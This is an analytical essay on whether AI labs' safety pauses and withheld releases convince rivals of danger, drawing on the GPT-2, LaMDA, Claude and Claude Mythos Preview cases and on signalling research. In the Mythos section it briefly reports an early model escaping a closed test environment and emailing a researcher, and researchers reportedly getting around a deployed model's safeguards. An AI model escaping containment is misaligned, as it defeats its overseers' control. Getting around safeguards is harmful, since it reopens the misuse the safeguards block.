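Leahy, by contrast, described how the warning affected him. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into "a myth", and that it was "much cooler to do something scary". He also suspected OpenAI of hoarding information out of greed. Clark called him and explained the misuse risks in more detail. The call changed some of Leahy's beliefs, but he still leaned towards publishing.

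A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of very advanced AI, then argued to Leahy that GPT-2 itself might do little harm, but that developers of more dangerous systems would one day need to delay a release without others mocking them or rushing past them. Leahy changed his mind at once. His copy turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's, but he wrote in *Addendum* that its exact strength mattered little to the overall situation.

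The Brown students drew the opposite conclusion. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 relied on the model being hard to copy, which they set out to disprove. They reported that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had copied it, and put the computing cost of one training run at about $50,000. Since others could do the same, they thought that publishing the model would mainly help people who wanted to detect machine-written text.

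Google's cloud division gave free computing power to the students and to Leahy, and also supported Grover and CTRL. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted people to publish papers using its chips because anyone who built on that work would have to rent the same chips. The cloud team asked the students to release their model quietly, to avoid headlines about Google handing out dangerous computing power. Google's competition with Nvidia for customers ended up disrupting OpenAI's release schedule.

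The delay therefore caused at least some of the copying. Even so, public access to the full model came months later than it would have if OpenAI had published everything in February. It's harder to tell whether the warning sped up research, because OpenAI had also published a paper showing record results on several standard tests, and other laboratories could see from the paper alone that larger models worked better.

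By August, OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions it had released and knew of five other groups that had copied the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed to the decision to publish in November. The harm OpenAI had warned about had not appeared by then, and competitors could reasonably take that into account when they heard the next warning.

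### Google's chatbots before ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot almost three years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In January 2020 its researchers described Meena, a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on social media conversations. Shevlane records that they withheld the model and offered no public demonstration, citing the difficulty of making it safe and unbiased. They said they might release it in the coming months. In May 2021 Google demonstrated Meena's successor, LaMDA, but did not release it as a product. In August 2022 it began letting some members of the public try a limited version.

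Google was cautious about LaMDA mainly because the model might give offensive or false answers, which would hurt a company that people trust for information. It never said that LaMDA was too dangerous for the world. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, told staff in December 2022 that Google had more reputation to lose than a start-up did. A rival that accepted this explanation had little reason to slow down, because the risk was much smaller for a little-known company.

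Two of the engineers behind the chatbots, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its own chatbot to the public in September 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". He was talking about Google's search business, and treated Google's hesitation as a commercial opening.

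By waiting, Google lost two leading engineers and the chance to introduce the public to chatbots, and it then had to rush out Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors were also reacting to new competition from Microsoft, but the fall suggests that Google had been right about how much it could lose from a chatbot's mistakes.

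OpenAI very likely would have launched a chatbot whatever Google did. It had sold access to its language models since 2020 and had been training them to follow instructions. But Google's cautious delay left the market open, and made ChatGPT's success larger than it would have been against an established Google product.

### Claude, 2022

Anthropic also had a chatbot before ChatGPT appeared, the first version of Claude, but held it back for about six months because of doubts about its safety. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, says the company also held Claude back because it wanted to use it for safety research first and preferred not to demonstrate capabilities well ahead of what the public already had.

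The best-known case for treating this as a costly signal comes from *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 CSET report by Helen Toner and two co-authors. The report mainly covers how governments can reveal and judge intentions in AI, but one of its three case studies is about private companies and their language models. It argues that Anthropic, by waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product, showed its willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. The report classes this sacrifice as an instalment cost.

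Anthropic gave up months of revenue and the chance to be first when it held back its chat assistant in 2022, and OpenAI became the company that most people associated with chatbots. But rivals mostly couldn't see this signal at the time, because Anthropic didn't announce that it was withholding a product. Competitors could read its research papers on training chat assistants and guess that it had a good one, but a young company could have had many other reasons for not releasing a product. Anthropic explained its decision only after ChatGPT had been out for more than three months.

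One person has speculated that word of Claude's abilities reached OpenAI privately and encouraged it to build ChatGPT, but gave this only about a 30% chance. OpenAI also had its own reasons to build a chatbot. If the speculation were true, the quiet delay would have backfired, since OpenAI would have learned about the capability without receiving any warning.

So the delay can't have taught rivals about a hazard in 2022. From 2023 onwards they could treat it as evidence of Anthropic's character, since the company had once put caution ahead of being first, but that evidence weakened with time. Critics say Anthropic had led early investors and staff to expect it would release only second-best models, then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as advancing the frontier. Anthropic may simply have changed its mind as the market changed, but a rival would be unwise to predict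 its next decision from the one it made in 2022.

The report had its greatest effect inside OpenAI, because Toner sat on its board. According to an email that the New York Times saw and Futurism quoted, Sam Altman told her that the report put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, an American regulator, was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing* relayed the Times's account that he then tried to remove her. In November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed him, but he returned within days.

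People involved disagree about how much the report mattered. According to Fortune (2024), Toner said matters reached a crisis after it appeared, but the four directors acted because years of experience had convinced them they couldn't believe what Altman told them. OpenAI rejected her account. Its chair, Bret Taylor, pointed to a later review of the dismissal. According to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims 'toxic atmosphere' and 'outright lying' prompted Altman coup*, that review found that the board had acted for other reasons.

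The essayist Gwern (2023) argued that the report was a pretext for removing Toner, which would have given Altman a temporary majority on the board. He could then have appointed allies to make the majority permanent. On that reading, the quarrel was about control of OpenAI and had little to do with Claude. Altman's email offers some support for this, since he complained about the damage to OpenAI but did not dispute that Anthropic's delay had been sincere.

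### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

Anthropic took the opposite approach on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to offer it to the public. In testing, the model had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, some of which human reviewers had missed for decades. The Next Web reported that an early version had also escaped a closed test environment and emailed the supervising researcher to say it had succeeded. The escape suggested a loss-of-control hazard, but Anthropic said it withheld the model because hackers could misuse it.

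In addition to warning about the model, Anthropic published a 244-page technical report on it, the first it had issued for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

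Google, one of the launch partners, competes with Anthropic to build the best models. Its security engineers could see what Mythos Preview could do, so Google didn't have to rely on Anthropic's word. This is a great advantage of restricted access over not releasing a model at all. But it also gave Google a close look at the capability it would have to match.

Anthropic expected rivals to catch up. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland centre CPPPE, describes the aim as letting defenders get ahead before less responsible developers acquired equivalent capabilities. Such a plan can work even if no rival slows down, provided defenders use the time well.

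#### The charge of fear-based marketing

About two weeks later, Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". He told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that the announcement was like telling people you had built a bomb and then offering to sell them a shelter for $100 million. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* also quotes him as conceding that some of the safety concerns would be legitimate. More broadly, he complained that fear helps a company argue that it alone should control AI. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI would lean towards wider releases.

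Altman's company, OpenAI, had faced the same accusation over GPT-2. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark had both put their names to that model's announcement in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, and Altman was now making the accusation against them. He also had an obvious interest in persuading customers that they weren't missing much.

Anthropic's published terms answer part of his complaint. The $100 million in its announcement was the value of the free usage it promised participants, and it pledged another $4 million to open-source security groups. But the free usage probably cost Anthropic less than its list price, and the company had already priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. The delay also brought Anthropic a lot of attention. As with GPT-2, a rival couldn't infer much from the sacrifice alone. The vulnerabilities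 were much better evidence because the partners could check them.

OpenAI's conduct was closer to Anthropic's than Altman's remarks suggest. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had a similar system for its own models with strong hacking abilities, giving unrestricted access only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. This suggests that OpenAI took the hazard seriously while Altman mocked the way Anthropic described it, though OpenAI may have reached the policy from its own tests rather than by copying Anthropic. In August, OpenAI cited the possible hacking ability of its unreleased Astra model as one reason for pausing some training.

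#### The release in June

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that on 28 May Anthropic said it had made "swift progress" on safeguards and would offer models similar in strength to Mythos Preview to all customers within weeks. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. The same day, it launched Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, for a small group of vetted users.

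The quick release gave sceptics a new argument. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson sympathised with those who see Anthropic's warnings as scaremongering for marketing, and noted that the public version came only two months after the model described as too dangerous to release. Fable 5 also cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, and a warning about a model's capabilities could be a very effective way to build demand for an expensive product.

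Anthropic replied that the safeguards had changed. When a user asks Fable 5 for help with certain tasks in hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passes the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that cannot complete the riskiest tasks. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune that the company felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). She told Axios that the filters were deliberately cautious and would catch some harmless requests too. Anthropic had said in April that wider access would depend on building such safeguards, so the release was at least consistent with the original warning.

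Whether that reply succeeds depends on how well the safeguards work. Three days after the launch, the US government issued its export control order, reportedly because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's protections. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* pointed out that Anthropic had itself judged the unprotected model too risky for the public, so an easy way around the protections would make Fable risky as well. Anthropic said that probably no developer could make a model impossible to trick, and that Fable's safeguards were the strongest so far. Others disputed that the researchers had bypassed anything, since they had only asked the model to fix some code.

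If the capability was as dangerous as Anthropic had claimed, the April restriction was justified, but the June release came too soon unless the safeguards were strong. The marketing charge holds only if the capability was never very dangerous, and the evidence is against that. In later tests, Anthropic found that Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write a working attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows.

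Another safeguard sent some Fable 5 requests about building advanced AI to the weaker model, at first without telling the user. Anthropic cited the danger of AI speeding up its own development, but critics suspected that the company wanted to avoid helping competitors. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, sarcastically proposed that the laboratory with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Anthropic apologised for hiding the downgrades and made them visible, but kept the restriction. It also acknowledged that its terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing ones, which it called standard in the industry.

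There is little sign that the warning slowed rivals, and only weak evidence that it sped them up. In May, Amodei estimated that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that the model rivalled Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on important tests. The release may have been a response to Mythos, but Moonshot had probably begun the work before April and had strong commercial reasons to catch up anyway. Doing well on general tests also doesn't establish that Kimi K3 was equally good at hacking.

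The warning's effect on officials is easier to trace. In response to Mythos, Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, called for a German institute for AI safety. Within two months of the announcement, Anthropic had given about 150 more organisations access, which let them look for flaws in their own software before a rival's model made those flaws easy for anyone to find.

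## How distrust changes the reading

Sam Altman dismissed the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview as marketing, while Claudia Plattner took it as a reason to found a national institute for AI safety. Their interests differed, but even people with nothing at stake can draw different conclusions from the same act, depending on what they already believe about the danger and the sender.

### The same pause, four conclusions

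In the earlier Bayes' rule example, the rival assumed that a leader with no problem would slow down and cite safety only 5% of the time. The table below varies that made-up figure and the rival's starting belief in danger. The 20% chance of a stall and the other figures stay the same.

| Rival | Belief in danger before | Chance that a leader with no problem would stage a slowdown | Belief in danger after |
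|---|---|---|---|
| Already worried | 30% | 5% | 59% |
| As before | 10% | 5% | 31% |
| Unworried | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| Distrustful | 10% | 50% | 12% |

The worried and unworried rivals both come to think danger is more likely, but the gap between their estimates grows from 29 percentage points to 55. The distrustful rival hardly changes its estimate, because it thinks a healthy leader would stage a pause half the time anyway.

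A pause that requires a larger sacrifice can persuade the distrustful rival if that rival accepts that a bluffing developer couldn't bear the loss. With the earlier figures for a hard-to-fake slowdown, it would put the probability of danger at 69%. The same slowdown would bring the unworried rival to only about 18%, and evidence about the hazard itself would probably raise its estimate more. A larger sacrifice wouldn't persuade a rival that suspects the leader of training in secret, because that rival doesn't believe the leader has given anything up.

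### Experiments on receivers

It is rarely possible to tell from history whether costly signals persuade anyone, because they arrive mixed with speeches, intelligence reports and memories of earlier disputes. To avoid this problem, Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, ran three controlled experiments on deterrence. Some senders were randomly assigned high resolve, meaning a strong reason to stand firm. Senders could sink costs, or give up resources to show their determination. Those with high resolve were more likely to do so, as the theory predicts, but receivers did not give way as the senders expected.

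The sacrifices therefore carried information about the senders, but the receivers failed to act on it. A leading developer that gives up weeks of training could make the same mistake as Quek's senders, assuming that its rivals have understood and planning on a response that they don't make.

The size of the cost matters too. In later experiments on the four cost mechanisms, Quek found that signals with low sunk, instalment or tied-hands costs were no more credible than costless ones, while high costs added a lot of credibility. Reducible costs, which the sender recovers by keeping its word, were the only kind that added credibility even when low. If rivals judge developers in the same way, a very short pause may not make a warning of danger more credible, but a modest transfer of staff to safety work may.

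Those experiments dealt with threats, but Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) studied costly reassurance in *The Price of Peace*, using the 2015 agreement under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. In their two survey experiments on the American public, the participants most likely to change their minds were broadly the doves, who needed reassurance least. Hawks, who needed it most, were less responsive, so a costly signal widened the gap between the two groups' opinions.

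Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, the habit of welcoming evidence that fits one's outlook and dismissing evidence that doesn't. That is plausible, although the worried and unworried rivals in the table also moved apart while reasoning without bias. Either way, the difficulty for a developer is that its pause will make the most impression on people who were already inclined to believe it.

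In a third survey experiment, *Quick on the Draw*, a representative sample of the American public accepted the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as evidence of hostility, but did not accept the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. If rival developers judge the same way, starting one large training run might undo the goodwill a developer gained from several pauses.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to companies. Executives can fall into wishful thinking as easily as voters can, and a rival chief executive has far more to lose by believing a warning than a survey participant does. But a rival's engineers can look for the reported fault in their own models, and if they find it, their opinion of the leader hardly matters. Ordinary Americans could not check Iran's intentions this way. The survey results therefore probably predict how voters and politicians will react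 to a pause better than how technical staff will.

### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

Experiments aside, there are reasons to expect reassurance to fail more often than threats. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) starts from the premise that a state making threats wants to seem more determined than it is so that others make concessions, while a state offering reassurance wants to seem friendlier than it may be so that others don't take precautions against it.

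A state that intends to carry out a threat may lose nothing by making it. A government that publicly promises to defend a territory, and means it, never suffers the political damage of backing down, whereas a bluffing government may. Determined states can therefore make the strongest threats available, and bluffers struggle to match them. Even the weapons a state buys to support its threat are useful to it if it really intends to fight.

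An honest sender usually has to give something up to reassure others. A peaceful state that cuts its army to calm one neighbour also becomes weaker against all the others. Peaceful states therefore tend to make small gestures, which hostile states can copy without losing much.

A developer that pauses to reassure one competitor likewise loses ground to all the others. If it has found a dangerous fault, it at least gets a safer model, and the harm this avoids is H in the separating condition. If it has found nothing and only wants to show that it won't exploit others' restraint, H is zero, so the pause is worthwhile only if its rivals' response makes up for everything it loses by pausing.

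When a leading developer slows down for safety, it often warns rivals that it has found something dangerous and implies that it won't take advantage of them if they slow down too. A rival might accept the warning and test its own models, but still refuse to slow down because it doesn't trust the leader to stay slow.

Yoder notes that a rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later, so its present behaviour is a poor guide to its future conduct. The same is true of a developer whose next model might put it far ahead. Its rivals can see that it is careful now, but they need to know how it will behave when they can no longer catch up.

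An act is also hard to interpret when it can have several motives. Yoder's example is China's push for control of the South China Sea, which might be about natural resources, military power, shipping or national identity. Washington cares much more about some of these than others. Anthropic's pretraining delay in November likewise had two purposes, alignment and security. A Chinese developer could take the alignment work as a warning about its own models and the security work as a precaution against China.

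Yoder thinks reassurance is still possible. One remedy is for the receiver to take limited precautions whatever the sender does, so that a hostile sender gains less by pretending to be friendly. For an AI developer, that could mean slowing down only partly when the leader pauses. The leader would then gain less from a sham pause, so its pauses would be better evidence of danger.

### Flyorov and the missing papers

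A distrustful rival may also take restraint as a sign of hidden progress. In 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had co-discovered spontaneous nuclear fission two years earlier, was a junior officer in the war against Germany when he came across some recent foreign scientific journals. Articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from them, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

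The Linda Hall Library recounts that Flyorov found no work on fission from England, the United States or Germany in two years. He wrote to Stalin that the Germans and the Anglo-Americans must both be working on a fission bomb, and that the Soviet Union needed its own programme. Wikipedia's *Georgy Flerov* dates the letter to April 1942 and quotes his plea to "build the uranium bomb without delay". According to the Nuclear Museum, he also wrote to Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who later led the Soviet project.

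The inference was good because fission was new and exciting, and physicists in three countries were unlikely to have lost interest in it at the same moment. Secrecy explained the silence much better. But he could not tell from the silence how far anyone had got. The American project was on its way to a bomb, while the German one never came close.

Flyorov's letter probably added to the pressure for a bomb, but spies had already reported most of what he guessed, and the Soviet programme began on a small scale. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, attribute the Kremlin's growing interest to Soviet intelligence, which had learned of the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. According to Scientific Russia, the army recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943 after spies had confirmed the Western work.

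Western physicists had not announced a pause or warned anyone of a danger, so the closest equivalent in AI is a laboratory that suddenly stops publishing or withholds a model without saying so. An announced slowdown offers rivals another explanation for the missing work, but a rival that disbelieves it has only the absence to interpret, as Flyorov did.

The earlier calculation can include this suspicion. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the leader is hiding a breakthrough, and that a leader hiding one would claim to be slowing down 60% of the time. If the rival subtracts that 20% from the probability of "neither" and keeps the other original figures, the announcement of a slowdown raises its belief in a hidden breakthrough to about 39%, but its belief in danger to only about 20%. Such a rival has more reason to hurry after the announcement than before it.

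### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Suspicion of this sort is most likely to matter between the United States and China. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) cite a finding that Chinese military researchers consistently linked Google DeepMind's abilities to American state power after the company's AlphaGo system mastered the board game Go. Someone who thinks of American companies this way might look for a government plan behind a pause at OpenAI or Anthropic.

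Washington's statements made such a pause harder to interpret. On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Two months earlier, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told American diplomats, in a cable obtained by Reuters, to promote the country's AI products as the best available and to describe foreign efforts to build rival systems from scratch as a waste of time. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) discusses the cable alongside the July petition in which more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to help pace development.

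A Chinese official could hear American engineers asking everyone to slow down while the American government tried to win the AI race. The official might conclude that the engineers were sincere and powerless, or that their appeal was meant for foreigners. Neither conclusion would be a reason to slow Chinese development.

China's leaders were promoting growth and openness. On 17 July, at a conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding countries, none of them a major Western democracy. He urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. The petition appeared later that month, so Xi was not responding to it, but Hajdari saw no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down.

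The Chinese business press was more direct about OpenAI's August pause. Cailian Press read it as a boast, and Yicai relayed the suspicion that it was an excuse. These readings show that some people in China were suspicious, but they come from journalists and internet users. Chinese officials or developers may have judged the pause differently in private. American commentators voiced much the same doubts, so the suspicion may have had little to do with distrust of the United States.

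Bessent's prediction fits China's public conduct, but it goes further than the evidence. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, has taken part in safety talks with Washington, and requires models to pass safety and content reviews before release. These steps fall short of agreeing to slow development, but they suggest that Beijing takes some AI risks seriously. No one has tested how China would respond to a long, government-backed American pause that it could verify.

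The prediction may also be partly self-fulfilling. A Chinese planner who believes Bessent will conclude that the United States won't pause, and can then use the same argument to oppose a slowdown in China.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Distrust also affects how Americans hear these warnings. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, accuses Dario Amodei of using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open-source models. This would be regulatory capture, in which a company bends regulation to serve its own interests. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) reports that Sacks compared a possible AI regulator to the offices that license American drivers. Sacks argued that models would wait in long queues for approval, while China would not accept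 the same limits.

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a set level of revenue or training spending, and others cover only the most advanced models. This defence is stronger than a general statement of good intentions because anyone can look up the exemptions in a bill.

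The exemptions deal with Sacks's point about small start-ups. They do less to reassure another frontier company, or an open-source developer whose models are good enough to fall under the rules. If a rule slows all the leading companies equally, whoever is ahead stays ahead, and companies trying to overtake Anthropic can reasonably object to that. Their objection doesn't affect whether the danger is real, since a company can profit from a rule that is also needed.

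Kahn sided mostly with Amodei. He pointed out that restaurants and carmakers still compete under safety rules, and that China already has stricter laws than the United States on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content. But China's laws on these matters do little to slow the training of a frontier model, so their existence doesn't resolve Sacks's worry about losing the race.

Rivals may learn more from a company's lobbying than from its executives' statements. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and critic of the industry, complained that technology companies have often said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to achieve the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills requiring outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Axios also reported OpenAI's reply that it was working on safeguards no government yet required, including a policy for disclosing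 serious incidents. A company might oppose a particular audit bill because the bill is badly written, but if the company opposes every rule that would bind it, rivals have good reason to discount its warnings.

Individual employees are harder to accuse of seeking regulatory capture. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September because he did not want to contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI to build uncontrollable systems. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Someone who resigns and criticises both companies gains nothing from rules that favour his former employer. His departure is evidence that he was sincere, and rivals can learn from it that at least one insider was alarmed.

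### Can a state make its restraint credible?

Winning trust is even harder for governments than for companies. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They worry that an adversary might attack first if it expected the United States to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way against everyone indefinitely. Holding back from using an advantage is different from pausing training, but in both cases a government or company wants others to believe in its self-control.

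In their model, sacrifices alone would not convince such an adversary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a preventive war would do 50 units of harm to the United States, and that dominating its adversaries would be worth 100 units to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would sacrifice up to 50 units to avoid the war. The aggressive government would sacrifice up to 150, because it would avoid the war and then dominate as well. The aggressive government would therefore make any sacrifice that the restrained one would.

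This reverses Spence's condition, since the sender that the signal is meant to expose has the most to gain from sending it. Similarly, a developer that plans to race ahead while its rivals slow down may value their trust more than an honest developer does, and give up more to get it.

A penalty for breaking the promise can work even when a sacrifice fails. If domination carried a penalty of 120, even the aggressive government would lose 20 by attacking its adversaries, so it would leave them alone. The adversaries would not need to know which type of government they faced.

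It is hard to find a penalty that would still hurt. A country strong enough to dominate the others might no longer care what they could do to it, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Governments also change, so one president's sincere promise is little evidence of what the next will do. One of the paper's more speculative ideas is to keep many American AI chips in a country that could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Americans would keep using the chips remotely.

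Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to make credible if adversaries are sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, though a combination of major policy changes and technical breakthroughs might make it possible. They are more hopeful about the situation they consider realistic, in which adversaries don't know whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, or what it would do with it. Reassurance then only has to convince adversaries that an attack isn't worth the risk, which is much easier than removing all doubt.

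Even a sincere attempt at restraint could alarm the other side, much as the missing papers alarmed Flyorov. If the Pentagon tightened its rules on autonomous weapons, or opened secret AI weapons programmes to more oversight by Congress, adversaries might suspect that it had a new capability it needed to control, and might speed up their own work in response. Patell and Guest think the oversight reforms would probably be worth that risk, because the reforms would be only weak evidence that a decisive advantage was near.

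## Whether the leader's hazard is also the rival's

A rival may believe the leader completely and still carry on because it thinks the danger applies only to the leader. Sometimes it will be right, because a developer that trains its models by other methods, tests them elsewhere and runs them on different software may face little danger from whatever the leader found.

### A formula for the shared hazard

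A slowdown raises the rival's estimate of its own risk by

**rise in belief that the leader found danger × chance that the hazard is shared × severity**

Severity is the harm the rival expects if it has the hazard. Strictly, the "chance that the hazard is shared" is how much more likely the rival is to have the hazard if the leader has it than if the leader doesn't. If the rival has a 20% chance of having the hazard whether or not the leader has it, the rival learns nothing about its own systems from the leader's discovery.

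Weak evidence of a shared hazard can matter more to a rival than strong evidence of one specific to the leader. In the earlier Bayesian example, an ordinary slowdown raised the rival's belief in danger from 10% to 31%, and a hard-to-fake one raised it to 69%. Suppose the hazard would do the rival 200 units of harm if the rival shared it. If the hazard probably comes from a training method that both developers use, the chance that the rival shares it might be 50%, and the ordinary slowdown adds 0.21 × 0.5 × 200 = 21 units to the rival's expected harm. If it probably comes from a mistake in the leader's own set-up, the chance might be 10%, and even the hard-to-fake slowdown adds only 0.59 × 0.1 × 200, or about 12 units.

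Whether the rival shares the leader's hazard depends on how similar the two developers' training methods, models and infrastructure are. A company that builds on the leader's own model, for example, inherits its faults. The answer also depends on timing, since a rival six months behind may be safe today only because its models can't yet do what the leader's did.

### Drug developers and their competitors' failed trials

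The best-measured parallel comes from the pharmaceutical industry. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) examined whether a company became more likely to abandon a project in the two quarters after a competitor abandoned a related one. He followed more than 10,600 projects, each pairing a drug with a disease, that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients.

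Krieger used a survival model, which estimates how likely a project is to end in each quarter if it has lasted that long. He compared projects whose developers had just heard of a competitor's failure with projects of the same age, for the same disease, whose developers had not. He counted two drugs as sharing a technology if they acted on the same biological target in the same way.

| What the failed project had in common | Change in the rate at which companies dropped their own |
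|---|---|
| Disease and technology | Up 109% |
| Technology only | Up 17% |
| Disease only | No significant change |

A competitor's failure in the same disease leaves a larger market for everyone else, but this commercial incentive made companies keener to continue only where competition was low. When the failed drug also shared their technology, the bad news far outweighed the incentive. The effect of a failure that shares both disease and technology is also much larger than the sum of the two separate effects, which would make companies only about 12% more likely to quit. Krieger's explanation is that a technology can fail in one disease and succeed in another, so its failure in the same disease is much more informative.

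In 2018, for example, the company Incyte announced that a new type of cancer drug had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own drug of that type, citing Incyte's failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of a similar drug, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal.

Krieger checked two other explanations for the pattern. The first was that companies working on similar drugs had found their own bad results at about the same time, but the effect was much the same among young projects, most of which couldn't have finished their first phase II trial. The second was that companies had used a competitor's failure as an excuse to formally end projects that were already dead, much as a stalled AI developer might use safety as an excuse. When he counted inactive projects as dead from the start, the results barely changed.

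Frontier AI developers belong in the table's top row, because they sell similar products and build them by similar methods. But even in that row, most drug companies continued their projects. Companies dropped about 1.2% of projects in an average quarter, and doubling that rate leaves roughly 97 in 100 still running. The drug figures probably overstate how readily an AI developer would stop, because a drug company saves money by abandoning a drug that won't work, whereas a hazardous AI model may sell very well. The figures are better evidence that companies can tell a relevant failure from an irrelevant one.

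Companies with drugs in phase III, the last stage of trials, did not react to competitors' phase II failures, which fits the idea that they relied on their own results by then. An AI developer that thinks it is ahead may likewise ignore a warning from a rival it thinks is behind. Companies also reacted less to a failure in a different disease when many other competitors were still testing the same technology. They could wait for the next result, as an AI developer might wait to see whether a third laboratory reports the same problem.

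### Competitors that stay, leave or go quiet

Drug companies usually have to disclose which drug failed and in which disease, but AI developers may see only that a competitor has stopped. *Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) models two firms racing for a prize that only one can win. Each firm has private evidence about whether the research is promising, pays to stay in the race, and sees only whether the other is still in it. A firm stays as long as its expected winnings in the next moment exceed the cost of staying for that moment.

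Firms with worse evidence quit sooner, so each firm takes the other's staying as good news and stays longer than it otherwise would. When one quits, the other learns from the timing how bad the quitter's evidence was, and may then quit immediately and regret not having left earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the "survivor's curse".

The same reasoning can apply to danger. Suppose two developers use the same training method, and each has seen a few worrying test results but is reassured because the other is continuing. When the leader stops, the rival loses that reassurance and learns that the leader had bad results too, which adds to the evidence from its own tests. A slowdown should therefore have the most effect on a rival that already had doubts.

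In the model, a firm that quits can't afford to come back, and competitors are unlikely to notice a temporary suspension. A training pause, by contrast, is both public and easy to reverse. It shows only that the leader's evidence was bad enough to justify a few weeks' delay, so the survivor's curse should be weaker than if the leader gave up the method for good. The leader can also find that it stopped too early. If the rival carries on after seeing the leader's evidence, the rival's own evidence may be reassuring, or it may just care less about the risk.

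A developer might stop without saying so publicly. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, study two firms that begin on a risky line of research, which may be a dead end, and can switch to a safer but less valuable one. Neither can see what the other is working on. A firm that reaches the dead end switches silently, because it gains a head start on the safer line while its competitor wastes time on the risky one. The firm benefits from hiding what it found unless the safer line is worth nothing.

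This secrecy causes two kinds of waste. The competitor may keep working on something the other firm already knows to be worthless. Or it may give up on a good line of research too early, because it has had no success and suspects that the other firm has found a dead end without disclosing it. In the model, the less productive firm always gives up first.

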